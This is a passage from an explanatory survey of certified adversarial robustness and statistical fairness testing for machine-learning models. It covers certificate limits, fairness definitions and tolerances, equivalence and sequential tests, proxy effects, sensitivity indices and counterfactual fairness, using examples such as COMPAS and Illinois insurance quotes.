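| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value | 57.19% | 35.49% |
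| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | Total length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | Total length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | Total length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | Total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Models with provable robustness are much less accurate than those without it. When each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, CNN-7 certifies less than half as many images as the RobustBench leader classifies correctly under AutoAttack, and it misclassifies far more clean images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57%, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model.

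The LipNeXt figures look better partly because the permitted change is much smaller. A change with a total length of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by only 0.65 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 gives a total length about 12 times as great, so the 81.7% can't be compared with the leaderboard's figures.

Certified accuracy rises slowly as networks get larger. For a total length of 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 14.2% to 22.4%, but doubling the network from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters contributed only 1.3 points of that gain. For a total length of 36/255, their 41.2% is barely above the 40.7% of an earlier network, though the earlier network also trained on artificially generated images and theirs did not. They did use generated images for the CIFAR-10 results in the table. According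 to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

A LipNeXt certificate takes one run of the network. Verifying the CNN-7 networks takes much longer. Ladner and colleagues report that, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or about 830 hours of computing without an answer. Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 60.28% for a wider version of CNN-7 and 66.04% for a narrower one. But the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one, so the true figure could be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower.

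Transformers, which underlie most current language models, are harder to certify this way. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by weights that themselves depend on the input, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Researchers have designed versions of attention with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

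### Does a certificate make a model secure?

A correct proof has an advantage over an attack test because no later attack can overturn it for the same model and perturbation set, even if AI agents become much better at finding weaknesses. But Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, and that current guarantees may be "security theater".

Their main objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether a decision is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the input. If an applicant hides enough debt to lower the predicted chance of default from 14% to 5%, the prediction is well below the bank's 10% cutoff, and the falsified application could receive a large certified radius.

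Brau and colleagues make the same point about correctness while defending certificates, so the two sides don't disagree about the mathematics. Before release, the certifier knows the right answers for the test data, and certified accuracy counts only correct decisions. Once the model is in use, nobody knows the right answer when an application arrives. The certificate is still informative if the bank knows how much an applicant can falsify. If the radius around the received application is larger than that amount, an honest version would have led to the same decision. The applicant who hid the debt succeeded only by altering the application by more than its radius. How much an applicant can falsify depends on which payslips and credit records the bank checks, not on the network.

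Another objection is that attackers don't have to keep to the certifier's measure of distance. Cullen and colleagues prove that a guarantee under one measure can shrink drastically under another. If an attacker can alter all d values of an input at once, a Euclidean radius of r only guarantees protection against changes of up to r/√d per value. For a small color image, a radius of 36/255 therefore covers changes of only 0.65 per value on the 0 to 255 scale. Rotating an image can also change many pixels by large amounts while leaving the object recognizable, so a small radius doesn't protect against rotation.

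Researchers can respond by certifying other kinds of change. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text classifiers that measures distance by the number of edits. The verification competition includes a benchmark on camera movements, although these are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Verifiers can also prove properties other than stability. One benchmark tests whether a larger input always produces a larger output. For the bank, a proof that more debt never lowers the risk score could be more useful than a small certified radius. The risk score f would fail this test for applicants with the longest credit histories.

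Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This is sensible when attackers can only query the model, but it achieves little if they have a copy of a network with a known L, since they can compute the radii themselves.

They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead companies to neglect other defenses. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and call for research on how users understand such claims. More precise wording can solve part of the problem. "Certified robust" conveys much less than "the decision is correct and provably stable for 41.2% of test images, under changes with a total length of up to 36/255".

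Errors in the certifying software are a more immediate concern. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe how flaws in a published certifier led it to certify a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on nearly all of them. They also note that a common method for calculating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and makes every certified radius too large. Other methods approach from above, so stopping them early makes the radii smaller but still valid. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training, so its L may not be exactly 1, as its certificates assume. Whoever certifies a model can look for such faults by attacking it inside its certified radii, where a single successful attack would prove that a certificate is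 wrong.

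## How is fairness tested against a tolerance?

A fairness test checks whether a disparity, such as the gap between a bank's loan approval rates for men and women, is within a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Before testing, someone has to choose which disparity to measure, how much of it to tolerate, and whether the bank must prove that it complies or the auditor must prove that it doesn't. Each choice can change the verdict.

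### Three definitions of group fairness

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the bank approves a loan, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay it, and A the applicant's group, a or b. With a tolerance of δ, three common definitions are:

Demographic parity: |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| ≤ δ

Equal opportunity: |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)| ≤ δ

Predictive parity: |P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)| ≤ δ

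Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups. Equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who would repay, which is hard for a bank to measure because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Predictive parity compares repayment rates among the people it approved.

If the groups repay at different rates, the three definitions can't in general all hold exactly. The share of a group that is both approved and repays can be written in two ways:

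approval rate × repayment rate among the approved = base rate × approval rate among repayers

The base rate is the share of the whole group that would repay. Suppose the bank approves 60% of each group and 95% of those it approves repay, so 57% of each group is approved and repays. If the base rates are 90% and 80%, the bank approves 63% of the repayers in the first group and 71% in the second. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, cite Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) for the general result, and point out that choosing a definition is therefore a value judgment. But with base rates of 90% and 86%, the gap among repayers would be only 3 points, so the model would meet all three definitions at a 5-point tolerance.

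The definitions also conflict in practice. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained networks to predict who earns more than $50,000. On one census data set, a network trained to give men and women equal rates of positive predictions had a demographic parity gap of 0.4 points but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points. A second network, trained with a looser constraint, had gaps of 14 and 2 points respectively. At a 5-point tolerance, the first network passes only the demographic parity test, and the second passes only the equal opportunity test.

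The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfies predictive parity. The counts in *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online textbook chapter, support both claims:

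| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12 |
| Labeled high-risk | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24 |
| Labeled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21 |
| Reoffended, among those labeled high-risk | 63.0% | 59.1% | 4 |

At a 5-point tolerance, the observed gaps would pass predictive parity and fail the other two tests by a wide margin.

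### The burden of proof

Suppose the bank approves 60% of men and 56% of women in a test sample, and the tolerance is 5 points. The observed gap of 4 points is within the tolerance, but the true gap could be larger or smaller. With n people in each group, the one-sided 95% confidence limits are approximately

gap ± 1.645 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44)/n]

With 2,000 people per group, the upper limit is 6.6 points and the lower limit is 1.4. The verdict then depends on the rule:

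| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the model if the data show any gap | 1.4 is above 0 | Fail |
| Fail the model if the data show a gap above 5 points | 1.4 is below 5 | No failure |
| Pass the model only if the data show a gap below 5 points | 6.6 is above 5 | No pass |

The first rule doesn't take the tolerance into account, so almost any model would fail it given a large enough sample. The second is easier to pass with a small sample, because a bank that tests only a few applicants will rarely find strong evidence that its model is unfair.

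Huang and Hooker recommend the third rule, known as equivalence testing. Drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine works like the original. Under this rule, the disparity counts as too large until the company uses data to show otherwise. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A model passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The bank's model would get this verdict with 2,000 applicants per group. With 20,000 per group and the same approval rates, the interval's upper limit would fall to 4.8 points and the model would pass.

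This rule suits certification because a certificate is a claim that the model complies. However, it can require a large sample when the true gap is close to the tolerance. For an 80% chance of passing, the bank needs about 30,000 applicants per group if the true gap is 4 points, but only about 3,300 if it is 2 points. Reducing the disparity therefore also reduces the sample the bank needs. For a small ethnic group, there may not be enough applicants to prove compliance at any reasonable tolerance.

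An auditor who has to query the model one case at a time can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each query, Pitsiorlas and colleagues calculate the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance, and divide it by the likelihood under the best-fitting explanation with a gap within the tolerance. They stop and conclude that the model violates the tolerance if the logarithm of this ratio rises above 2.77, or that it complies if the logarithm falls below −1.56. With a demographic parity gap of 17 points and a tolerance of 5, reaching a verdict took about 200 queries on average. With a gap of 9 points it took about 2,400, and more than a quarter of the runs reached no verdict within 4,000 queries.

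Equal opportunity was harder to audit because only people who actually earned more than $50,000 counted. For two networks with gaps of about 8 points, 70% and 80% of the runs were inconclusive even after using all 3,362 suitable records. The stopping values come from nominal error rates of 5% for failing a compliant model and 20% for passing a non-compliant one. A certifier would want these rates swapped. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the stopping values as working rules and don't claim that they guarantee either error rate.

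### A test that certifies violations

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a test that puts the burden of proof on the auditor. The auditor decides in advance which direction of disparity is harmful, and then tests

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀

where ε is the true disparity and ε₀ is the tolerance.

Their method, empirical likelihood, doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. It gives each of the n records a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The product of the weights is largest when each is 1/n, and the weighted disparity is then simply the observed one, ε̂. The method next looks for weights that make the disparity equal ε₀ instead. The further ε̂ is from ε₀, the more unequal these weights have to be and the smaller their product. If L(ε) is the largest possible product for a disparity of ε, the test statistic is

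T = −2 ln[L(ε₀)/L(ε̂)] if ε̂ > ε₀, and T = 0 otherwise

A disparity counts as a violation at level α if T exceeds the upper 2α point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 2.71 for α = 5%. The test uses 2α because, when the true disparity is exactly the tolerance ε₀, the observed disparity falls below ε₀ about half the time, which makes T zero. False alarms are less frequent when the true disparity is below the tolerance, so in large samples the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

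Suppose we know that the bank approves 60% of men, and it approves 53% of a sample of 2,000 women. The observed gap is 7 points and T is 3.2, which is large enough to conclude that the model violates the 5-point tolerance. If the bank instead approves 56% of the women, the gap is 4 points, T is 0 and the test detects no violation. This doesn't certify compliance, because the test can also miss a violation when the sample is too small. Tang and colleagues say it remains difficult to build a powerful test with the hypotheses exchanged, so that the null hypothesis is a violation. For a simple difference in approval rates, we can already certify compliance by checking that the upper confidence limit on the gap is below the tolerance.

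They checked the test on simulated data with 30 to 1,000 records and a tolerance of 0.25. As intended, it rarely raised a false alarm when the disparity was well below the tolerance. In small samples of skewed data, it found more violations than a standard t-test. They also simulated audits of 26 groups at once, with 1,000 records in total. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits. But with so few records per group, it missed most moderate violations. When the data were normally distributed and every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.20, it detected 12% of the violations.

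The "sensitivity" in the paper's subtitle, which mentions "sensitivity screening", means statistical power, the chance of detecting a violation that exists, and is unrelated to sensitivity analysis. For early warnings, Tang and colleagues offer two tests that are more powerful but raise more false alarms. The stronger one detected 46% of the violations in the same simulation, but when every group was exactly at the tolerance, it wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits.

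The design of these screening tests is questionable. Part of the statistic measures the difference between two halves of a group's records, and the expected difference is zero however unfair the model is. This part mostly adds false alarms, and the tests flag about 5% of perfectly fair groups however large the sample. An auditor could instead run the main test with a higher α. At the paper's settings, the stronger screening test has a 12.6% chance of flagging a single group exactly at the tolerance, which is comparable to running the main test at α = 12.6%. By the paper's large-sample formulas, if the main test catches a violation 64% of the time at α = 5%, the screening test would catch it 74% of the time, and the main test at α = 12.6% would catch it 80% of the time.

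Tang and colleagues apply their tests to predictive parity in COMPAS, counting scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. At 90% confidence, the main test finds that the high-risk label was right at least 2.51 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The test therefore finds a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points. The result supports Northpointe's claim that the label is no less reliable for Black defendants, but it doesn't address ProPublica's complaint about people who did not reoffend.

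The 2.51-point bound also looks too high, because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as known when it was estimated from only 854 people. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. Tang and colleagues report a violation of the 1-point tolerance at both confidence levels, but with this correction the violation holds only at 90%.

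Some subgroups differ much more. Among defendants labeled high-risk, white women under 25 reoffended at a rate at least 15 percentage points below the overall average. Tang and colleagues calculate these bounds separately for each subgroup without correcting for the number of subgroups, and one subgroup they flag has only 27 people, so such results are better treated as reasons to collect more data than as findings.

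### Proving individual fairness for every input

A model can pass a group test and still reject someone because of their age, as long as such cases balance out. Individual fairness rules this out. In the strict version that verification researchers use, a model f is fair if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

for every combination x of ordinary inputs and every pair of values, s₁ and s₂, of the protected attribute.

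Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, calculate the exact share of inputs that a model treats fairly. They use ensembles of 50 decision trees with a maximum depth of three, so each tree has at most eight paths. Inputs that follow the same path through every tree form a "box" and get the same score. There are up to 8⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) combinations of paths, although no input can follow most of them.

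A logic solver searches for pairs of boxes that have opposite decisions and contain inputs differing only in the protected attribute. Suppose a loan model approves everyone in a box of applicants under 50 who earn €30,000 to €40,000, and rejects everyone in a box of older applicants who earn €35,000 to €50,000. If the boxes don't differ in any other input, the model is unfair to everyone in them who earns between €35,000 and €40,000, because changing only their age can reverse the decision. Adding up all such regions gives the unfair share of the input space. If time runs out, the method still gives upper and lower bounds on that share.

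The method finished all 25 tests, including five of robustness, within the ten minutes allowed for each. The best of three versions of an earlier approach finished nine. A model for a bank's marketing campaign treated 91.8% of inputs fairly with respect to age, and a credit model 99.96%. Even in the credit model, Zhao and colleagues collected almost a million unfairly treated inputs in 32 seconds, while the best existing testing tool found 1,930 in an hour. The percentages count every possible combination of inputs equally, however unlikely, so they aren't shares of real applicants. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of trees, which limits the method to fairly small ensembles.

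Proofs for neural networks are harder to obtain. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that Fairify, an earlier verifier, proved 19 of 25 classifiers unfair and none fair, and was inconclusive on the other six. They therefore try to make a network fair from the start. They begin with tiny random weights, so the network's output barely changes with the input and fairness is easy to prove. Fairify verified such starting networks for six data sets in 2 to 38 minutes each.

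During training, Zhang and Sun's software randomly replaces the protected attribute in some records with another value. They argue that a training step keeps the network fair if each weight's gradient is the same for every value of the attribute, or if the gradients for different values cancel out. They choose the replacement probability so that the gradients cancel on average.

The networks had five hidden layers of 64 to 4 neurons. When they were trained for fairness, changing the protected attribute altered none of their decisions on the test data. With ordinary training, changing gender altered 74% of decisions on a law school data set. Fairness training usually reduced accuracy only slightly, by less than one percentage point on average, although on COMPAS accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took about 2% longer. Another network, with 8.4 million parameters, reached 84.9% accuracy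 on census data.

Zhang and Sun say the trained networks need no further verification, but their proof doesn't fully support this. The main theorem shows only that a network is "expected" to be fair after a training step, since it relies on averages and small steps. Actual steps use random samples, so small deviations could accumulate. They ran the verifier on the starting networks but not the trained networks. A certifier should verify the final network, or at least describe its fairness as a test result.

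A much simpler way to meet this definition is to leave the protected attribute out of the inputs. Zhang and Sun don't compare their method with this. The imaginary bank's loan model doesn't use sex, age or ethnicity, so it is individually fair in this sense without any special training.

### Do proxies survive the test?

The main objection to this kind of proof is that it changes the protected attribute but leaves everything correlated with it fixed. Suppose the loan model approves 70% of applicants from one postcode and 40% from another. If two-thirds of one ethnic group live in the first postcode and two-thirds of another group live in the second, the approval rates are 60% and 50%, a disparity of 10 points, even though no applicant's decision depends on their ethnicity once the postcode is fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that their census model treated 100% of inputs fairly with respect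 to race and gender. The solver needed less than a tenth of a second, which suggests that the trees didn't use those attributes. The result doesn't rule out a large disparity through occupation or working hours.

One way to address this is to let the other inputs vary too. Zhao and colleagues ran tests in which each numerical input could change by up to 10% of its range. Any model with a cutoff would fail such a test for people near the cutoff, so their method can restrict the test to decisions the model makes with high confidence. Varying the numerical inputs catches some cases where similar people get different decisions, but the tests keep categories such as postcode fixed.

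Another option is to also require a group test. Demographic parity picks up the effect of every proxy, whether or not anyone has identified it, but it also counts differences that reflect real risk. Conditional demographic parity therefore compares groups after adjusting for risk factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. Huang and Hooker applied it to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. All 34 insurers failed the test, and after adjustment for local risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, drivers in mostly non-white zip codes would pay $34 to $158 more per year.

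Huang and Hooker also tested for proxies directly. The auditor fits a regression that predicts the price from a suspected proxy and the legitimate factors, then adds the protected attribute and fits it again. If the proxy's coefficient changes, the proxy was standing in for the protected attribute. They flag a proxy if the change is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient. The usual formula for significance treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. It flagged none of the insurers, while their corrected formula flagged 16.

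These results depend on which risk factors the auditor accepts. The insurance industry objected that the measure of local risk, an average across insurers, was a poor substitute for each company's own risk model. If the industry is right, part of the price gap could reflect real differences in risk. Huang and Hooker use the data to illustrate their method, not to prove that any insurer intended to discriminate.

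## How does sensitivity analysis test a fairness result?

The dispute over the Illinois insurers depended on an assumption about risk that the price data couldn't confirm or refute. Sensitivity analysis can show how far a fairness result depends on such an assumption. It can also measure how strongly a protected attribute influences a model's output and identify the inputs through which it does so.

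### Fairness definitions as sensitivity indices

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse et al., 2021) shows that several fairness definitions amount to requiring a sensitivity index of the protected attribute to be zero. Demographic parity, for example, holds when every group has the same average decision, so the variance of the group averages is zero. Dividing that variance by the total variance of the decisions gives the attribute's first-order Sobol index.

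| Fairness definition | What must be zero | Matching index |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Variance of the groups' average decisions | First-order Sobol index |
| Equal error rates | Variance of the groups' average errors | First-order Sobol index, calculated on the errors |
| Strict individual fairness | Variance of decisions among people whose other inputs are identical | Total Sobol index |
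| Equalized odds | Variance between groups among people with the same actual outcome | Conditional Cramér–von Mises index |

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would default. The Cramér–von Mises index compares whole distributions of the output, but for a yes-or-no decision it is a share of the decision's variance.

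Protected attributes usually correlate with other inputs, so Bénesse and colleagues use the four indices mentioned earlier, first-order and total, each with and without the effects of correlation. They tried this on three simulated scores that depend on an ordinary input X and a protected attribute S, each with variance 1. The formulas give these values for S:

| Score | Correlation between X and S | First-order index, including correlation | Total index, excluding correlation |
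|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The score 2X does not use the sensitive attribute S, but S accounts for a quarter of the score's variance because X and S are correlated. Like a loan model that uses postcode but not ethnicity, the score satisfies strict individual fairness and fails demographic parity. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* matches individual fairness with the total index in its summary, but for correlated inputs it gives the version of the formula that excludes correlation. A certifier who calculated the version that includes correlation would fail models for using proxies that strict individual fairness permits.

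Bénesse and colleagues also draw causal conclusions from the indices. If the total index including correlation is zero, they conclude that the attribute has no effect on the output by any route. This conclusion can be wrong, because two effects can cancel. Suppose every woman earns €2,000 less than she would as a man, and the model adds €2,000 to women's incomes. Sex then affects the score through both income and the model's adjustment, but the index is still zero.

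Attributes can also act jointly. If a model approves only younger women and older men, and the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, men and women have the same approval rate, and so do younger and older applicants. An auditor who tested each attribute alone would therefore find no disparity. The first-order indices for sex and age are both 0, but the index for the pair is 1.

### A small index can hide a large disparity

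Suppose a model approves 70% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size. The ratio of the rates is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, so a hiring model with these rates would fail.

The overall approval rate is 60%, so the variance of the decisions is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's rate is 10 percentage points from the overall rate, so the variance of the group averages is 0.1² = 0.01. The Sobol index of group membership is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. Group membership therefore explains about 4% of the variance, and someone who read only the index might conclude that it hardly matters.

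The index is small because most of the variance comes from differences between applicants within each group, and because it depends on the square of the gap. It also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 5% of applicants, the index falls to 0.009, even though that group's members are no better off. With equal groups and an overall approval rate of 60%, a gap of 5 points gives an index of 0.0026. So the usual practice of ignoring inputs with very small indices would be a mistake here.

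A certifier should set the tolerance in percentage points or as a ratio, and use the index to look for problems. The index is convenient for attributes such as age because the analyst doesn't have to divide people into age bands first, but it doesn't show which ages the model disadvantages.

### Tracing a disparity to its inputs

A bank that finds a disparity will want to know which inputs produce it. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, answer this with what they call fairness influence functions. If a model approves a share p of a group, the variance of its decisions there is p(1 − p). Dividing by the rejection rate, 1 − p, gives back p. The gap between two approval rates is therefore a difference between two scaled variances, and the Sobol decomposition can split each variance among the inputs. The influence of an input, or of a combination of inputs, is

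its part of the variance in the favored group / that group's rejection rate − its part of the variance in the other group / that group's rejection rate

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree that determines eligibility for health insurance from fitness and income. It doesn't use age, but fitness and income both vary with age. The tree accepts 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 0.53. They attribute 0.355 of this gap to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two together. These add up to about 0.51, and estimation error accounts for the rest.

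They then lowered the income threshold for people with low fitness from 0.69 to 0.55, which admitted more elderly people. The acceptance rates became 70.7% and 70.6%. Fitness still had an influence of 0.322, but income's was now −0.388, and their joint influence was 0.07. These add up to 0.004, so the rates are nearly equal because two large influences offset each other. A change in the incomes of elderly applicants could therefore bring the gap back, which is useful to know before release.

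The method can also attribute the disparity to the wrong input, because it uses only the variance within each group. Suppose one ethnic group lives entirely in postcode A and another entirely in postcode B, and the model requires an income of €30,000 in A and €40,000 in B. In both groups, 60% earn more than €30,000 and 40% earn more than €40,000, so the approval rates are 60% in A and 40% in B. Postcode doesn't vary within either group, so the method gives it zero influence and attributes the whole 20-point gap to income, even though the groups have the same income distribution. The same error occurs if the model uses ethnicity directly. The bank should therefore check the explanation by giving everyone the same postcode and measuring the disparity again. In this example, the disparity would disappear.

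Some methods examine single decisions instead. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) uses two local sensitivities, or slopes, for each input: how strongly it bears on a person's protected status and how strongly it affects the prediction. It multiplies the two and adds up the products across inputs. If the slopes for protected status are 0.5 for postcode and 0.1 for income, and the slopes for the prediction are 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. The measure relies on gradients, so it is of little use for decision trees. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) replaces known proxies with neutral values and flags an applicant if the decision changes. This takes two queries per applicant and works for any model, but it can't detect proxies that weren't already listed.

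### Wrong labels, missing people and earlier policies

The methods so far take the test data as given. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, study what happens to a fairness result when the data differ from what the auditor wants to measure. They consider three problems:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one. A company might judge a hiring model by performance reviews, which can themselves be discriminatory.
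- Some people may be missing, such as the applicants a bank turned down.
- The organization's other policies may have influenced the outcome. If an older model charged one group higher interest, more of its members may have defaulted for that reason.

These problems are common. Fawkes and colleagues list 12 benchmark data sets that involve a real decision. All 12 have at least one of the problems, and eight have all three.

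The procedure begins with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The auditor needs to observe only each person's group, recorded outcome and decision. The auditor then chooses a sensitivity parameter, which limits how serious the problem can be. For wrong labels, it is the share of records in which the recorded and real outcomes differ. For missing people, it is the share of the population absent from the data, and for earlier policies, it is the policy's average effect on the outcome. Software then searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and the limit, and finds the smallest and largest disparity they allow. This is feasible because yes-or-no variables can respond to one another in only finitely many ways. If the search stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

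A small example shows why some fairness measures are more fragile than others. The imaginary bank tests its loan model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. According to the records, 800 people in each group repaid and 200 defaulted. The model approves 600 of those who repaid and 40 of those who defaulted in each group, so all the observed disparities are zero. The table shows how many wrong repayment records could conceal a gap of 5 points.

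| Measure | Observed in each group | Wrong records needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 640 of 1,000 approved | No number is enough |
| Equal opportunity | 600 of 800 repayers approved | 50 (2.5%) |
| Predictive parity | 600 of 640 approved borrowers repaid | 32 (1.6%) |

In the worst case for equal opportunity, 50 rejected people in one group defaulted but were recorded as having repaid. The approval rate among repayers in that group is then 600/750, or 80%, compared with 75% in the other. For predictive parity, 32 approved people in one group might have defaulted without a record of it, which lowers their group's repayment rate from 93.75% to 88.75%. Demographic parity doesn't use repayment records, so errors in them can't affect it. The percentages in the last column are breakdown values, which would be smaller if they accounted for sampling error.

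Fawkes and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 data sets, using three types of model and six fairness constraints, and calculated how large the disparities could be as bias increased. On average, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile, but the order varied between data sets. For example, predictive parity for positive decisions was especially fragile on the COMPAS and credit card data, while predictive parity for negative decisions and equality of false negative rates were the most fragile on the German credit and law school data.

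Several small data problems together can make a fairness result meaningless. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on census data, Fawkes and colleagues allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of people being missing from the data. The upper bound on the disparity then reached its maximum possible value, so the test could no longer rule out any degree of unfairness.

These are worst cases, and assumptions about how the errors arise can narrow them considerably. In the COMPAS data, the outcome is a recorded new offense, so some people who reoffended are counted as if they hadn't. Suppose this is the only kind of error, and among reoffenders in the same group, the chance of getting caught is unrelated to the risk label. Then the recorded reoffenders in each group are a representative sample of all reoffenders in that group, and the share labeled low-risk equals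 the group's true false negative rate, however many offenses go unrecorded.

That assumption may well be wrong. If police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, and people there also tend to get higher risk scores, the recorded offenders are not representative. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first, then adding others to show which ones produce the reassuring result.

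The robustness of demographic parity alone is not a reason to choose it. A bank that wants to know whether it rejects creditworthy people from one group more often needs to measure equal opportunity, even though the result depends on imperfect records. People missing from the data can affect demographic parity too, unless the bank has kept the applications of everyone it turned away and can run the model on them.

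### Guessing who belongs to which group

Fawkes and colleagues assume that each person's group is known, but lenders often don't record ethnicity, so auditors infer it from names or addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model that is fair with respect to people's most likely groups can still be unfair with respect to their actual groups.

Suppose a city has four equally large districts in which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people belong to group A, and everyone else belongs to group B. An auditor assigns everyone in the first two districts to A and everyone in the other two to B. If a model approves everyone in the first and third districts and nobody elsewhere, it approves 50% of each assigned group. The true approval rates are 65% for A and 35% for B, so the audit misses a gap of 30 percentage points.

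*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that inferred race can make a measured disparity smaller or larger. It concludes that tests using inferred race are useful for diagnosis but are not definitive measures of discrimination. A certifier could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their ethnicity and compare the answers with the inferred groups, though people who answer may differ from those who don't.

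### Counterfactual fairness and hidden causes

Strict individual fairness changes the protected attribute and holds every other input fixed. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever the attribute has influenced. If discrimination at work has lowered an applicant's income, the comparison is with the income the applicant would have had as a member of the other group. For someone with attribute a and other characteristics x, the definition requires

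P(Ŷ under a′ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ under a = y | X = x, A = a)

for every other group a′ and every possible prediction y. Nobody can observe these alternative lives, so the auditor has to calculate them from a causal model, which might leave out something important.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) test this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In the assumed graph, race influences both inputs, and earlier grades influence test scores. They fit an equation for each input and calculate the residuals, which are how far a student's grades and test score lie above or below the equations' predictions. A model that uses only these residuals is counterfactually fair if the graph is right.

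A hidden cause such as private tutoring might raise both grades and test scores, and the residuals would then be correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues assume a correlation p, refit the equations and calculate what each student's record would have been if the student were of a different race. Unfairness is the average squared difference between the model's predictions for the real and the altered records. Repeating this for many values of p gives a curve, which an expert can use to find the correlation at which the unfairness becomes unacceptable. With more than two inputs, an optimizer searches for the combination of correlations, up to a limit, that gives the most unfairness.

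In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with health as the outcome, gave a similar curve. In both cases, unfairness remained below that of ordinary models trained with or without race. The comparison is inexact, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness as the distance between those models' predictions and the fair model's.

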